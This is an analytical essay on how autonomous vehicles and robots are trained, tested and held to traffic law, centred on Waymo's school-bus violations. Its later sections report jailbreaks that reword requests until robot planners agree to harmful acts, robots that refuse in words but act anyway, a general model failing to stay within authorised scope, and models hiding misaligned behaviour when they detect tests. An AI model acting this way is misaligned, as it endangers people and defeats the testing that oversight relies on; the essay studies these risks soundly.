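Rules also differ between jurisdictions. In most US states, oncoming drivers need not stop for a school bus on the other side of a divided road, but the states differ on what counts as a divider. Breaking a rule is also sometimes lawful, for example when a police officer waves the van through a red light. Whoever encodes the rule can add that exception, but then the van has to recognise a police officer and distinguish a wave that means "go" from one that means "stop".

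### Waymo and the school buses

On August 20, 2025, Waymo released new driving software, which reached much of its driverless fleet in mid-September. On September 22, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a school bus from a side street. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near students getting off, and past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

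In Austin, Texas, school bus cameras also recorded Waymo cars improperly passing the buses. In November the school district cited 19 violations and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school. In one violation, according to The Straits Times, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo refused to suspend service during those hours, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

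Waymo announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles on December 5 and filed it on December 10. It had already installed the new software on them between November 5 and 17. In the filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo linked 12 citations from September 25 to November 14 to the defect and reported no collisions.

The violations continued. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists four more, on December 11, 13 and 19 and January 12, which brought the Austin total to 24. Another followed on January 14. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* reports that, when the count was 22, children were visible in seven of the videos. Counts for Atlanta range from six, in The Straits Times, to nine since May 2025, the figure the schools gave Blad. In *The Waymo School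 Bus Problem*, Koopman suspects many more in places where buses have no cameras, and complains that the public has twice heard the problem was fixed.

Human drivers do this too. Austin had issued more than 7,000 such citations, so 24 is a small share. The district's police respond that about 98 percent of those who got a citation in the first semester didn't get a second. That comparison is unfair to Waymo in one way, because it sets a whole fleet against single drivers. But it also shows why a software fault is different, since every car in the fleet repeats the fault until the company finds the cause, while a fine only has to change one driver's behavior.

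Two federal agencies are still looking for that cause. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, opened its case in January 2026 and expected it to take 12 to 14 months, so its findings may come in early 2027. In November 2026, NHTSA replaced its first investigation with the query into whether the recall worked. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on NHTSA's filing.

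### Rule, perception or learned behaviour?

Waymo's recall filing attributes the problem to a conflict between two rules. Its software has features to keep cars from holding up "priority vehicles", including school buses. These features had not caused this problem until the August release changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking it, and moved the car forward to make room. The update stopped the software from ranking making room above staying stopped.

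In the terms used above, two rules were in the wrong order, and nobody noticed until a change in the prediction software brought them into conflict. A replay test using the school-bus formula could have caught the problem before release, because the test doesn't require knowing why the car moves off. But it would have worked only if the test scenes included a bus that the new software misread in this way.

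The explanation doesn't seem to cover every violation. Atlanta's count begins in May and Austin's in the first week of classes in August, but the new software didn't reach most cars until September. Any recorded violations from before then must have had another cause, and so must those after the update.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a public account of one of these. On the morning of January 12, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus in Austin. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The car's software evidently included the rule, since otherwise it would not have sent the question. The immediate failure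 was a person's wrong answer to a question of perception that the software had not settled, and it had nothing to do with the order of rules.

A log with readable intermediate outputs could sort the remaining incidents.

| What the log shows | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| The software missed the bus or its signals | Perception |
| It saw the signals but expected the bus to pull out | Prediction |
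| It saw and predicted correctly, and a rule told it to move | The rules or their order |
| It saw and predicted correctly, and no rule accounts for the movement | Learned behaviour in the planner |

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a December 3 letter to Waymo, requires video of each incident alongside the car's planned path and the predicted paths of other road users. Where the video doesn't make the driving "fully interpretable", Waymo must add views of whatever else influenced the decision. It must also briefly explain each decision that led to a possible violation. US rules don't require such explanations before a car goes on the road, but an investigator can demand them afterwards, and a company that fails to respond can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day.

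The letter also asks how often each car has met a stopped school bus. Waymo speaks of thousands of encounters a week, but outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate without the count the letter requests. To establish the cause, the public would need the same material for the incidents after November 17, 2025, plus replays of those scenes on the old and new software. Another explanation from Waymo would not be enough on its own, because more violations followed the first one it gave.

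### Law in machine-readable form

Some researchers want machines to consult the law directly. Manas and colleagues describe a prototype database of traffic regulations that the US Federal Highway Administration began in 2021, and an experimental system that looks up the relevant law and has a language model interpret it for the planner. When the car approaches a school bus with flashing lights, the system retrieves the rule and the language model advises the planner to stop. This could help cars follow traffic laws that differ from place to place, but a language model can misinterpret a statute, and the quality of its advice depends on how accurately the scene is described to it.

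*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which would register every AI system, including vehicles and robots, and tie each to an identified person or company. Machine-readable legal documents attached to each system would set out what it may do. Software would evaluate these documents each time the system acts, and a clause would bring in the statutes, regulations and court decisions then in force. The design also includes a way to revoke a system's authority.

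The registry would add little for a delivery van, whose maker is already known. It would help more with software agents from different companies that deal with one another, which are the paper's main subject. The up-to-date legal clause is more useful for the van, which could cross a state border and immediately follow the new state's school-bus rule.

But it isn't clear what counts as an "act" for a policy that outputs new movements several times a second. The design separates clauses that a program can evaluate mechanically from those that require interpretation, and "careful" would have to go in the second group. Presumably another AI model would interpret it, and someone would have to check that model as well. AULA also wouldn't have helped on January 12, because even a perfect encoding of Texas law would have let the car go if its input was "No". The paper lists a formal specification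 and empirical validation among its open questions, so AULA is still a proposal without test results.

More modestly, authorities could publish official formulas for a few important rules, with the thresholds filled in and a set of recorded scenes to test them on. Companies could then run every software release through the same checks, and no company could pass by assuming better brakes. If a formula conflicted with the statute, a court would presumably follow the statute, so a good score would be evidence of lawful driving but not a defence unless the legislature made it one.

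## Training the machine to keep to the rules

A formula can show that the van broke a rule, but to change how the van drives, developers have to work on its learned policy. They can choose the examples the policy learns from, penalize it for breaches during training, or give it written principles. Some legal scholars want to take those principles from the law.

### Copying what people do

Most VLAs learn by imitation, which makes them more likely to repeat the recorded movements, whether or not those were lawful. Suppose that in 30 percent of the recordings from one stop sign, the driver rolls through at walking pace. A policy that fits the recordings perfectly and samples its movements according to their learned probabilities will also roll through on about 30 percent of its visits. If it instead always takes the most probable movement, it will always stop at this sign, but it will never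 stop at a sign where 60 percent of drivers roll through.

School buses pose the same problem. When the Waymo car drove past the bus in Austin on January 12, five other vehicles did too. Training data collected from that scene would have included six examples of vehicles illegally passing a stopped school bus.

Developers can delete recordings of drivers breaking the rules, for instance after finding them with an automatic check against formal traffic rules. But if only flawless driving remains, the training data contains no drivers who notice a bus late and correct the mistake, so the policy has no example to copy when it makes that mistake.

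A robot trained only by imitation doesn't reliably become safer when its perception improves. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested household robot policies in simulated homes and counted a cost whenever a robot did something unsafe. One family of policies, SPOC, had learned only by imitation. When one SPOC policy received correct information about the objects around it, its success at finding a named object rose from 58 to 82 percent, but its average cost also rose from 14.6 to 23.5. A larger SPOC policy more than doubled its success with the same information, while its cost stayed at about 17.5.

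### Reinforcement learning with a cost limit

In reinforcement learning, a policy tries out movements, usually in simulation, and training makes the movements that earn a high score more probable. To include safety, developers can keep two scores, a reward for progress on the task and a cost for each breach, and put a limit on the cost:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

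Here $r_t$ is the reward and $c_t$ the cost at time $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later events count a little less. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ means the average over all the runs the policy $\pi$ might produce. The policy should do the task as well as possible while keeping its average cost at or below $d$.

The usual way to solve this is to maximise the reward minus a weight $\lambda$ times the cost. Training raises $\lambda$ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it once the average falls below.

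SafeVLA applies this method to VLAs. The robots had to find an object, pick one up, or do both in turn, in scenes drawn from a set of 150,000 simulated homes. Zhang and colleagues deliberately placed five kinds of hazard in the robots' way:

- narrow corners where a robot gets stuck
- obstacles that it has seen but that are now out of view
- fragile objects close to the target
- precariously placed objects, such as a knife on the edge of a table
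- dangerous equipment, such as a hot stove.

The table gives the share of tasks completed, followed by the average cost per run.

| Training | Find | Pick up | Find and pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only (the SPOC policy that SafeVLA started from) | 43.0%, cost 13.5 | 86.0%, cost 10.3 | 14.0%, cost 14.0 |
| Reinforcement learning for task success only (FLaRe) | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 60.5%, cost 43.4 |
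| FLaRe with costs subtracted from the reward | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 |
| Cost limit (SafeVLA) | 86.5%, cost 1.9 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

SafeVLA's total cost over the three tasks was 83.58 percent lower than FLaRe's, and its robots completed slightly more tasks. The difference was even larger when Zhang and colleagues set tasks that the robots could not complete. FLaRe's average cost rose to 71.68, mostly from repeated collisions, while SafeVLA's was 2.20. The SafeVLA policy typically explored for a while and then moved little.

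These gains depend on the scenes used in training. A version that Zhang and colleagues trained in single rooms without the special hazards had an average cost of 5.01 on the finding task, compared with 1.854 for the full version. When they changed the colours in the scenes, the cost of the combined task rose from under 9 to 15.3. All these figures come from simulation. The hardware evidence is a demonstration in which a two-armed robot picked up objects and avoided obstacles, using object positions that a separate model extracted from the camera images.

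A policy that learns by trial and error also has to break the rules to learn the consequences, which nobody can allow near real children. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a "world model", a network that generates video of what would probably happen after a given movement, and penalizes the policy for the harm the world model predicts. The policy can therefore learn to avoid only the harms that the world model predicts correctly.

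### Why an average is not a legal duty

Suppose the van meets a stopped school bus on one trip in 500 and drives past it every time. Each violation counts as 1, and the limit is an average of 0.01 per trip. The van averages 1/500, or 0.002, which is a fifth of the limit, even though it never obeys the rule. A fleet that makes 50,000 trips a day would illegally pass 100 school buses a day.

Training would do little to correct this. Once the average is below the limit, the penalty $\lambda$ falls towards zero, and a breach that saves time becomes worthwhile. A statute that requires drivers to stop for school buses does not permit occasional breaches. Each pass is a separate violation, even if the van complied with the law on the other 499 trips.

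The limit can also be hard to justify in legal terms. Zhang and colleagues set SafeVLA's limit at 20 percent of the cost that FLaRe reached, a common practice that spares researchers from picking an arbitrary number. But this means the limit would have been twice as high if FLaRe's cost had been twice as high.

One possible repair is to set a separate limit for each rule and average its cost only over the scenes where the rule applies. The van would then score 1 per stopped bus, which would make the problem obvious. This works only for the scenes that someone thought to list. Another repair is to set $d$ to zero. Since costs can't be negative, the average is zero only if the policy never breaks the rule, as a prohibition requires. But training can only estimate that average from the scenes it samples, so a policy that has never encountered a school bus will have no recorded violations involving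 one. A stricter limit can also make the machine less useful. When Zhang and colleagues tightened their limit to 10 percent of FLaRe's cost, the robots' success rate seemed to drop slightly.

Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, object that a limit on the average still allows occasional critical violations. They replace the average over a run with its worst moment:

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\, \min_{t \ge 0}\, \gamma^t\, \ell(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s$$

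The margin $\ell$ is positive when a situation is safe and negative when the machine is breaking a constraint. If $V(s)$ is negative, every policy will eventually break the constraint from situation $s$. When a van travelling at 50 km/h is five metres from the boy, $\ell$ may still be positive because the van hasn't hit him yet, but $V$ is negative because the van can't brake in time. Training can use $V$ to teach the van to slow down earlier.

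ShieldVLA trains a second network to estimate this value. The policy learns only from the task reward where the estimate is well above zero, and learns only to get back to safety everywhere else. In five test environments, including two from SafeVLA's simulated homes, Tayal and Nambi report an average of 57 percent less cost than SafeVLA and a success rate 0.13 higher.

This is closer to a legal duty, but it still relies on averages in two places. The training formula takes the worst moment over time, but it averages over chance events between one moment and the next, such as whether a boy steps out. ShieldVLA also sets the strength of its safety training by comparing the average cost per run with a budget. The margin $\ell$ is also an estimate. A vision-language model rates each image on qualities such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room there is to manoeuvre, and the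 developers choose the weight of each rating. Contact with an obstacle and closeness to one each count for 5 of 19 points, though a legislature would probably have weighted them differently.

*VLSA* (2025) makes the more basic objection that a policy trained this way still has no explicit mechanism to enforce a boundary while it runs. The paper proposes a separate layer that corrects unsafe movements, which is close to a runtime monitor.

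Averages matter for some legal decisions. An authority that decides whether the van is as safe as a careful and competent driver has to look at rates, because no driver is perfect, and a cost limit could be a sensible target for that decision. But when a police officer has just watched the van pass a bus, meeting the limit doesn't settle whether that pass was legal.

### Written principles

Developers can also write the rules in ordinary language and have a model apply them. Google DeepMind calls such a set of rules a robot constitution. In its 2024 AutoRT project, it included an early version in the instructions to a language model that proposed tasks for office robots. Under these rules, the model was to reject tasks that involved people, animals or sharp objects.

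A constitution can also shape the model's training. In the general method, a model drafts an answer, checks it against a principle and rewrites it. Training then makes the model more likely to give the rewritten answer.

Google DeepMind has built the ASIMOV benchmarks to test how well models recognise physical danger. The first, released in 2025, drew on hospital injury reports and real scenes to generate situations that a robot should avoid. The highest rate of agreement with the desired answers was 84.3 percent, achieved with constitutions that a model had written from such data. Rates were lower with human-written constitutions or none. *ASIMOV Benchmark v2*, by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, tests whether models recognise, for example, that a box may be too heavy to lift or that nobody should hand a child hot coffee.

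These benchmarks mostly test judgement about described or filmed situations. The newest, ASIMOV-Agentic, comes closer to testing action. It covers robots in which one model plans and passes each step to a VLA, which moves the arms. It measures whether the planner refuses to make unsafe calls to the VLA, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain (Google DeepMind, 2026).

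The planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, was released on July 30, 2026. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) report that it outperforms other frontier models in following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. It also outperforms ER 1.6, which Graesser and Xu (2026) introduced in April in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*. In one test, ER 2 stopped a humanoid robot when a person came close and had it resume work once the area was clear.

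A planner can apply the right rule too late. In videos, ER 2 found critical moments, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3 percent accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. An error of that size may be acceptable when pouring coffee, but in the HomeSafe-Bench example, the water reached the radio only 0.27 seconds after the order to stop.

### Taking the principles from law

A company writes its own constitution and can change it. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) criticise the lack of public scrutiny in this process. They propose drawing on law, which at least ideally comes from legitimate and accountable institutions, and describe three ways to do so.

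The most direct approach is to use the content of legal rules as the training target, including rules that would apply if a human were acting. The van would then stop for a school bus because the vehicle code requires drivers to stop, even if the code never mentions software. Developers still have to decide which jurisdiction's law applies, how to interpret it, and whether to aim for a high probability of compliance or a formal guarantee. A cost limit like SafeVLA's offers at most a high probability of compliance.

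Law also supplies methods of interpretation. When the van meets a situation that no rule describes, such as a broken-down school bus with its lights still flashing, a model could compare it with decided cases or consider the purpose of a relevant rule. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that current systems can't yet make the complex value judgements this requires.

The third use is to model designs on legal institutions. Under agency law, a person who acts for someone else must sometimes ask for clarification, much as a planner must in ASIMOV-Agentic. This duty helps only if the person who replies gives the right answer, and the Waymo car in Austin asked but received the wrong one.

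Agency law also deals with incomplete instructions. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent whose principal wants a document sent by overnight mail but names no courier. The agent has implied authority to choose one, but a principal's authority never overrides the law. If the delivery company tells the van to arrive by six, it implicitly authorises the van to choose its route, but it cannot authorise speeding.

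O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues apply this idea to AI in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They want developers to build agents that refuse to break the law for their users, and they warn against "AI henchmen" that would be loyal to a user but indifferent to the law.

Kolt and colleagues call legal compliance a "lower bound", since lawful conduct can still be harmful. There is little evidence that anyone can train a system to comply. The paper notes that most existing evaluations measure how well a system performs legal tasks, such as interpreting a contract, and not whether it obeys the law while doing something else. A model could do well on these evaluations and still break the law by directing a van past a stopped school bus.

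### Refusing in words and refraining in action

In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2025), Hundt, Azeem and colleagues tested how several language models respond to requests for a robot to do something unlawful. The requests were written, and no robot carried them out. The researchers asked, for example, how a robot should treat people described by their religion, nationality or disability, and whether certain tasks were acceptable. Some models labelled people described as "mute" untrustworthy, but not those described as "able-bodied". Every model failed on some tasks, and several judged it acceptable for a robot to take away a person's wheelchair or cane.

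*SafeAgentBench* (2024) examined the same question in a simulated home, using 750 instructions, some harmless and some dangerous. The most cautious system rejected no more than about 10 percent of the detailed dangerous ones. Both tests used language models that developers have since replaced, so the exact rates are out of date.

A model that refuses a blunt request may accept a disguised one. For *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Robey and colleagues wrote a program that keeps rewording a harmful request until the robot's language model complies. It also checks that the output is a command the robot can execute. They tested it on a four-legged robot, a wheeled robot and a driving model with tasks such as delivering a bomb or hitting pedestrians, often with a 100% success rate.

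*BadRobot* (2024) describes systems that declined a request in words but still issued the commands to carry it out. A test based only on the text would count this as a refusal.

According to Google DeepMind's model card (2026), ER 2 is about as good as the general model Gemini 3.5 Flash at avoiding harmful content, but makes significant gains on physical-safety benchmarks. Being polite and lawful in text evidently doesn't determine how well a model judges physical danger.

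A planner's refusal also does not prevent harm if someone can send commands directly to the VLA. A harmful plan can consist of steps that seem harmless individually, such as "pick up the cane" and "put it in the hall". These are ordinary instructions to a VLA, which may have no information about who needs the cane.

Most of SafeVLA's breaches occurred when the robot knocked something over while fetching an ordinary object, with no bad instruction involved. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) varies the scene layout, the wording of the command and the camera image separately, and similarly finds that changes in layout and image reduce safety far more than ordinary changes in wording. For the van, which takes few spoken orders, testing what it does on an unfamiliar street therefore matters much more than testing whether it refuses bad orders.

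### Do worries about general models carry over?

In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a general model, after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The report does not concern robots, but if a company used such a model as a robot's planner, the robot might open the medicine cabinet when it had permission only to tidy the kitchen.

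Some of this worry clearly carries over. ER 2 belongs to the Gemini family of general models and can search the web and call any function a developer gives it. Robey's results show that people can talk a robot's planner into harmful acts, as they can a chatbot. Kolt and colleagues also cite evidence that language models sometimes recognise safety tests and conceal misaligned behaviour. A planner that behaved differently when tested would undermine the driving tests and simulations that approval depends on.

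The main reply is that a narrow driving policy pursues no open-ended goals. It repeatedly turns camera images into a path for the next few seconds. It has no web access and no task that exceeding its permissions would help it complete. Its only outputs are steering, throttle and braking, so the concept of "scope" hardly applies to it.

This reply is convincing for the van as long as its policy is that narrow. Building the policy on a language model, as some developers now do, doesn't by itself give the van open-ended goals. The tools the system can use and how long it pursues one task matter more. A van whose planner also negotiates delivery times, books repairs and reroutes the fleet would deserve much of the same suspicion as GPT-6.1 Astra.

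A narrow policy can still break the law. Waymo says its cars drove past school buses because the software prioritized making room over staying stopped. For a van with a narrow policy, the more urgent task is to find the rare scenes in which it breaks a rule. The maker of a household robot with a general planner also has to test whether the robot stays within its instructions.

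## Showing that the machine is safe enough

Even if a maker has trained its van to keep to the rules, the safety case must still give an authority reason to believe that the van will do so. It breaks the claim that the system is safe enough into smaller claims and offers evidence for each. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) points out that the same reasoning comes under scrutiny again in liability cases, so the boy's lawyers may read what the maker wrote about children and parked cars.

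### From one claim to many kinds of evidence

The top claim about the van might be that it poses no unreasonable risk on the listed streets and in the listed weather. Nobody can test that directly, so the maker splits it into smaller claims.

| Claim | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The maker knows the hazards | Hazard analysis, in which engineers list dangerous situations and their causes | Nobody thought of a hazard |
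| The van handles each known hazard | Simulation of many variants, track tests of a few | The simulator differs from the street |
| Unlisted situations add little risk | Test miles with a safety driver, later the driverless record | Some events are too rare to have turned up |
| A broken part doesn't cause a crash | Tests in which engineers disable a sensor or computer | Two parts fail together |
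| The company follows its procedures and will notice trouble after release | Process audits, fleet monitoring | Good procedures produced a bad van |

The hazard analysis lists the hazard that injured the boy, a child stepping out from between parked cars, and the maker decides that the van must do at least as well as an attentive driver. Engineers simulate the scene thousands of times, varying the speeds, the distances and the child's height. They repeat a few dozen variants on a track with a child-sized dummy, mainly to check that the simulated braking matches real braking. Test drives show how fast children run into the road. An auditor checks that someone followed up every failed run.

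The simulated pass rate is evidence about performance on the street only if the simulator matches the track and the simulated children move like real ones.

*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) recommends two kinds of acceptance criteria. A global criterion might limit injuries per million miles, while a scenario-based criterion applies to one kind of situation. A maker needs both, because a van that drives past every stopped school bus can still have a good injury rate.

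According to *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025), Waymo's safety case has three layers: the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour, and its operation in service. Waymo uses a separate "Case Credibility Assessment" to judge whether the argument and evidence deserve trust. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes one source of evidence, tests of urgent situations in which another road user does something surprising. Waymo compares its software's collision avoidance with that of a modelled driver who is unimpaired and whose eyes are on the conflict. This model is fairly close to the "careful and competent" driver of the UN and British rules.

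Several standards guide this work in 2026. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, such as a dead sensor. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as when the camera works but its software mistakes a child for a bin. UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should address, but doesn't set pass/fail thresholds. ISO/TS 5083 covers automated driving as a whole, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. None of these standards appears to require that anyone be able to read a network's internal states for the machine to count as safe.

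A well-organised safety case can still be wrong. *SCAV'18* (2018), a workshop report, says that safety cases typically represent the judgements of expert committees, and that both the evidence and the reasoning can be uncertain.

### How many miles would prove it?

Suppose the van fails at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per mile. Its chance of driving $n$ miles without a failure is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95 percent upper bound after a clean run is the rate at which that chance would be only 5 percent:

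$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

In 2016, researchers at RAND, a policy institute, applied this to the US traffic death rate, then 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show a lower rate, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than 12 years to drive that far.

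NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 1.10, which makes the requirement 273 million miles. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which raises the requirement to 294 million. The full-year figure is the fairer comparison because the first half of a year usually has a lower rate than the second.

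Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost enough under the formula if there were no deaths in those miles. A single death raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and the requirement to roughly 431 million miles. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because, it says, it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. The national rate is also only a rough comparison for Waymo, since it includes freeways and country roads.

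A record of zero crashes can look better than it is when the sample is small. Waymo lists a 100 percent reduction in serious-injury crashes for Atlanta, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles. At the local human rate of 0.22 per million miles, drivers would average about 1.9 such crashes over that distance and would have about a 15 percent chance of having none.

### Waymo's crash record

The record is much stronger across five metropolitan areas. The rates below come from Waymo. The counts and approximate intervals follow from its published reductions if the human rate is treated as exact.

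| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo crashes, and number expected from human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183, against 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80, against 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3, against 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

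The figures for human drivers cover passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same counties, weighted toward the areas where Waymo drives most. Both counts include crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo's vehicles had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected of human drivers. The smallest reduction was in rear-end crashes, with 88 causing injury compared with 169 expected.

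An earlier edition from Waymo, covering 170.7 million miles to December 2025, also implies three serious crashes, against an expected 38. The count apparently hasn't risen in the 100 million miles since. It could still rise, because Waymo doesn't count a crash as serious until it obtains the police report.

The newest peer-reviewed study, which Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published in 2025, covers 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that the study found an 85 percent reduction in suspected serious injuries. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo also had 88 percent fewer insurance claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for bodily injury than human drivers overall, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with drivers of the newest cars, the reductions were 86 and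 90 percent.

Waymo's own staff did much of this work, and the insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on the claims studies. Outsiders can check the calculations because the crash reports and mileage are public. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) uses a method that doesn't need mileage. It compares the mix of crash types for all companies that report driverless crashes, and finds that its results agree in direction with those of the rate studies. But the mix can't show whether crashes are rare, because a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

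The comparison rests partly on assumptions. By a national estimate, about 32 percent of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74 percent. The comparison doesn't adjust for time of day, though late-night driving is riskier. It also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, such as when two other drivers collide while avoiding it.

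A larger problem for the law is that the benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, whereas the UN and British standards refer to careful ones. We can't calculate careful drivers' crash rate directly because nobody knows how many miles they drive. If their injury-crash rate were half the average, Waymo's would still be about 64 percent lower than theirs. Waymo's rate would be higher than theirs only if theirs were less than 18 percent of the average.

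Analysts have raised two further limits, according to Quartz (2026): the data cover only pre-mapped urban roads, and catastrophic crashes are rare. In a September post, Waymo called its data "unequivocal", which is too strong for a comparison it describes as imperfect. But the reductions are so large that ordinary benchmark errors would probably not erase them.

### Trust without understanding

If a machine hurts far fewer people than the drivers it replaces, we may not need to understand its network. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers found out how it relieves pain, and researchers still don't fully know how lithium stabilises mood. Drug regulators ask for trials that show what a medicine does to patients. A convincing account of how it works is welcome, but patients can benefit without one.

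Understanding how something works can even mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, on the reasonable theory that irregular beats lead to sudden death. The drugs did suppress the beats, but a randomised trial found that patients on two of them died more often than patients on a placebo. An authority would have kept the drugs in use if it had relied on the mechanism instead of counting deaths. Someone who finds a clear "child" signal inside the van's network could make the same mistake by assuming that the signal makes the van safe.

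Waiting for an explanation can also lead to more injuries. Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. A rule that kept the cars off the road until someone could explain their networks would have eliminated most of that benefit, and the explanation would not have helped the people hurt in the meantime.

This is a strong argument for letting a machine with such a record continue to operate under the same conditions. The argument weakens the more the new conditions differ from those in which the machine built its record.

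### Where the record runs out

Rare events are hard to assess even with a fleet that has driven hundreds of millions of miles. Suppose a lone child steps out between parked cars on a wet evening once in every five million miles. Waymo's record would then contain about 54 such scenes. If the cars had avoided the child every time, the same formula would put the upper bound on the collision rate at 3/54, so they could still hit as many as one child in 18.

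Simulation can supply many more examples. When Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, its simulated software avoided all of them in the role of the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent in the role of the driver who had to respond. But these crashes had all happened to human drivers, so they don't cover mistakes that only software would make, such as pulling forward to make room for a stopped school bus. Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus violations, so they didn't show up in the crash record either.

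The record also covers only five areas and excludes freeways, so it couldn't resolve California's concerns about freeway construction zones. None of the five areas gets appreciable snow, but in July Waymo announced that it was preparing driverless operations in Denver, which does. It is also planning services in London and Singapore, where people drive on the left, and adding a new type of vehicle. Waymo tests before it launches, but until the cars build up a local record, the case for their safety has to depend mostly on those tests.

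The comparison with medicine is hardest to apply to software updates. A tablet contains the same molecule from year to year, and a company that changes the molecule has to produce new evidence. Strictly speaking, each new software release starts with zero miles of its own, but Waymo's figures combine all its releases because splitting the miles would weaken the statistics.

How much a software update sets back the safety evidence depends on the outcome being measured. In the spring of 2026 the fleet drove roughly 17 million miles a month. If every car switched to a new release, the fleet would need about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash, or less than a month of driving, to show that the release's rate of such crashes was below the human rate. To show the same for deaths, it would need about 16 months without a death or another update. An engineer could instead count the old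 miles at half weight and claim 136 million of them, but choosing "half" means guessing how much the software has changed in ways that affect safety.

Waymo reasonably replies that its safety case, not the crash record, supports the claim that a release is safe enough. It checks every new configuration against acceptance criteria, and the crash record helps confirm that this process works. After an update, the miles driven before it are therefore evidence about the company more than about the new software. But the August 2025 release passed this process with the school-bus defect.

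A household humanoid has hardly any safety record and no obvious human benchmark, since people don't keep statistics on, for example, scalds per hour of housework. If an authority required fewer than one serious injury per million hours, a thousand robots working eight hours a day would need 375 days without a serious injury to show it. An update to the VLA during that time would raise doubt about whether the earlier hours still count. Until the robots have built up that record, the maker has to rely on tests, force limits and hazard analysis.

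Tests are less useful if the machine behaves differently during them. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and fully clean their exhaust only during those tests. Researchers uncovered this by measuring the exhaust on the road. A learned policy could develop similar behaviour unintentionally, for example by braking for a stiffly moving track dummy but not for a running child. A general model used as a planner might also detect that it is being tested. Real driverless miles largely avoid this problem, but they come only after the authority has approved the machine's release.

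### The claim that driving data cannot support

All these cases depend on the claim that the mechanism that makes the van brake for children in tested conditions also works in untested ones. Interpretability could support that claim.

Driving data can't show that the machine is safe enough, because different mechanisms can produce the same record. For example, two vans might be trained and tested on scenes that nearly always show an adult near the child. If one van brakes for children and the other brakes for adults standing at the kerb, their records could be identical, but only the first would stop for a child who is alone.

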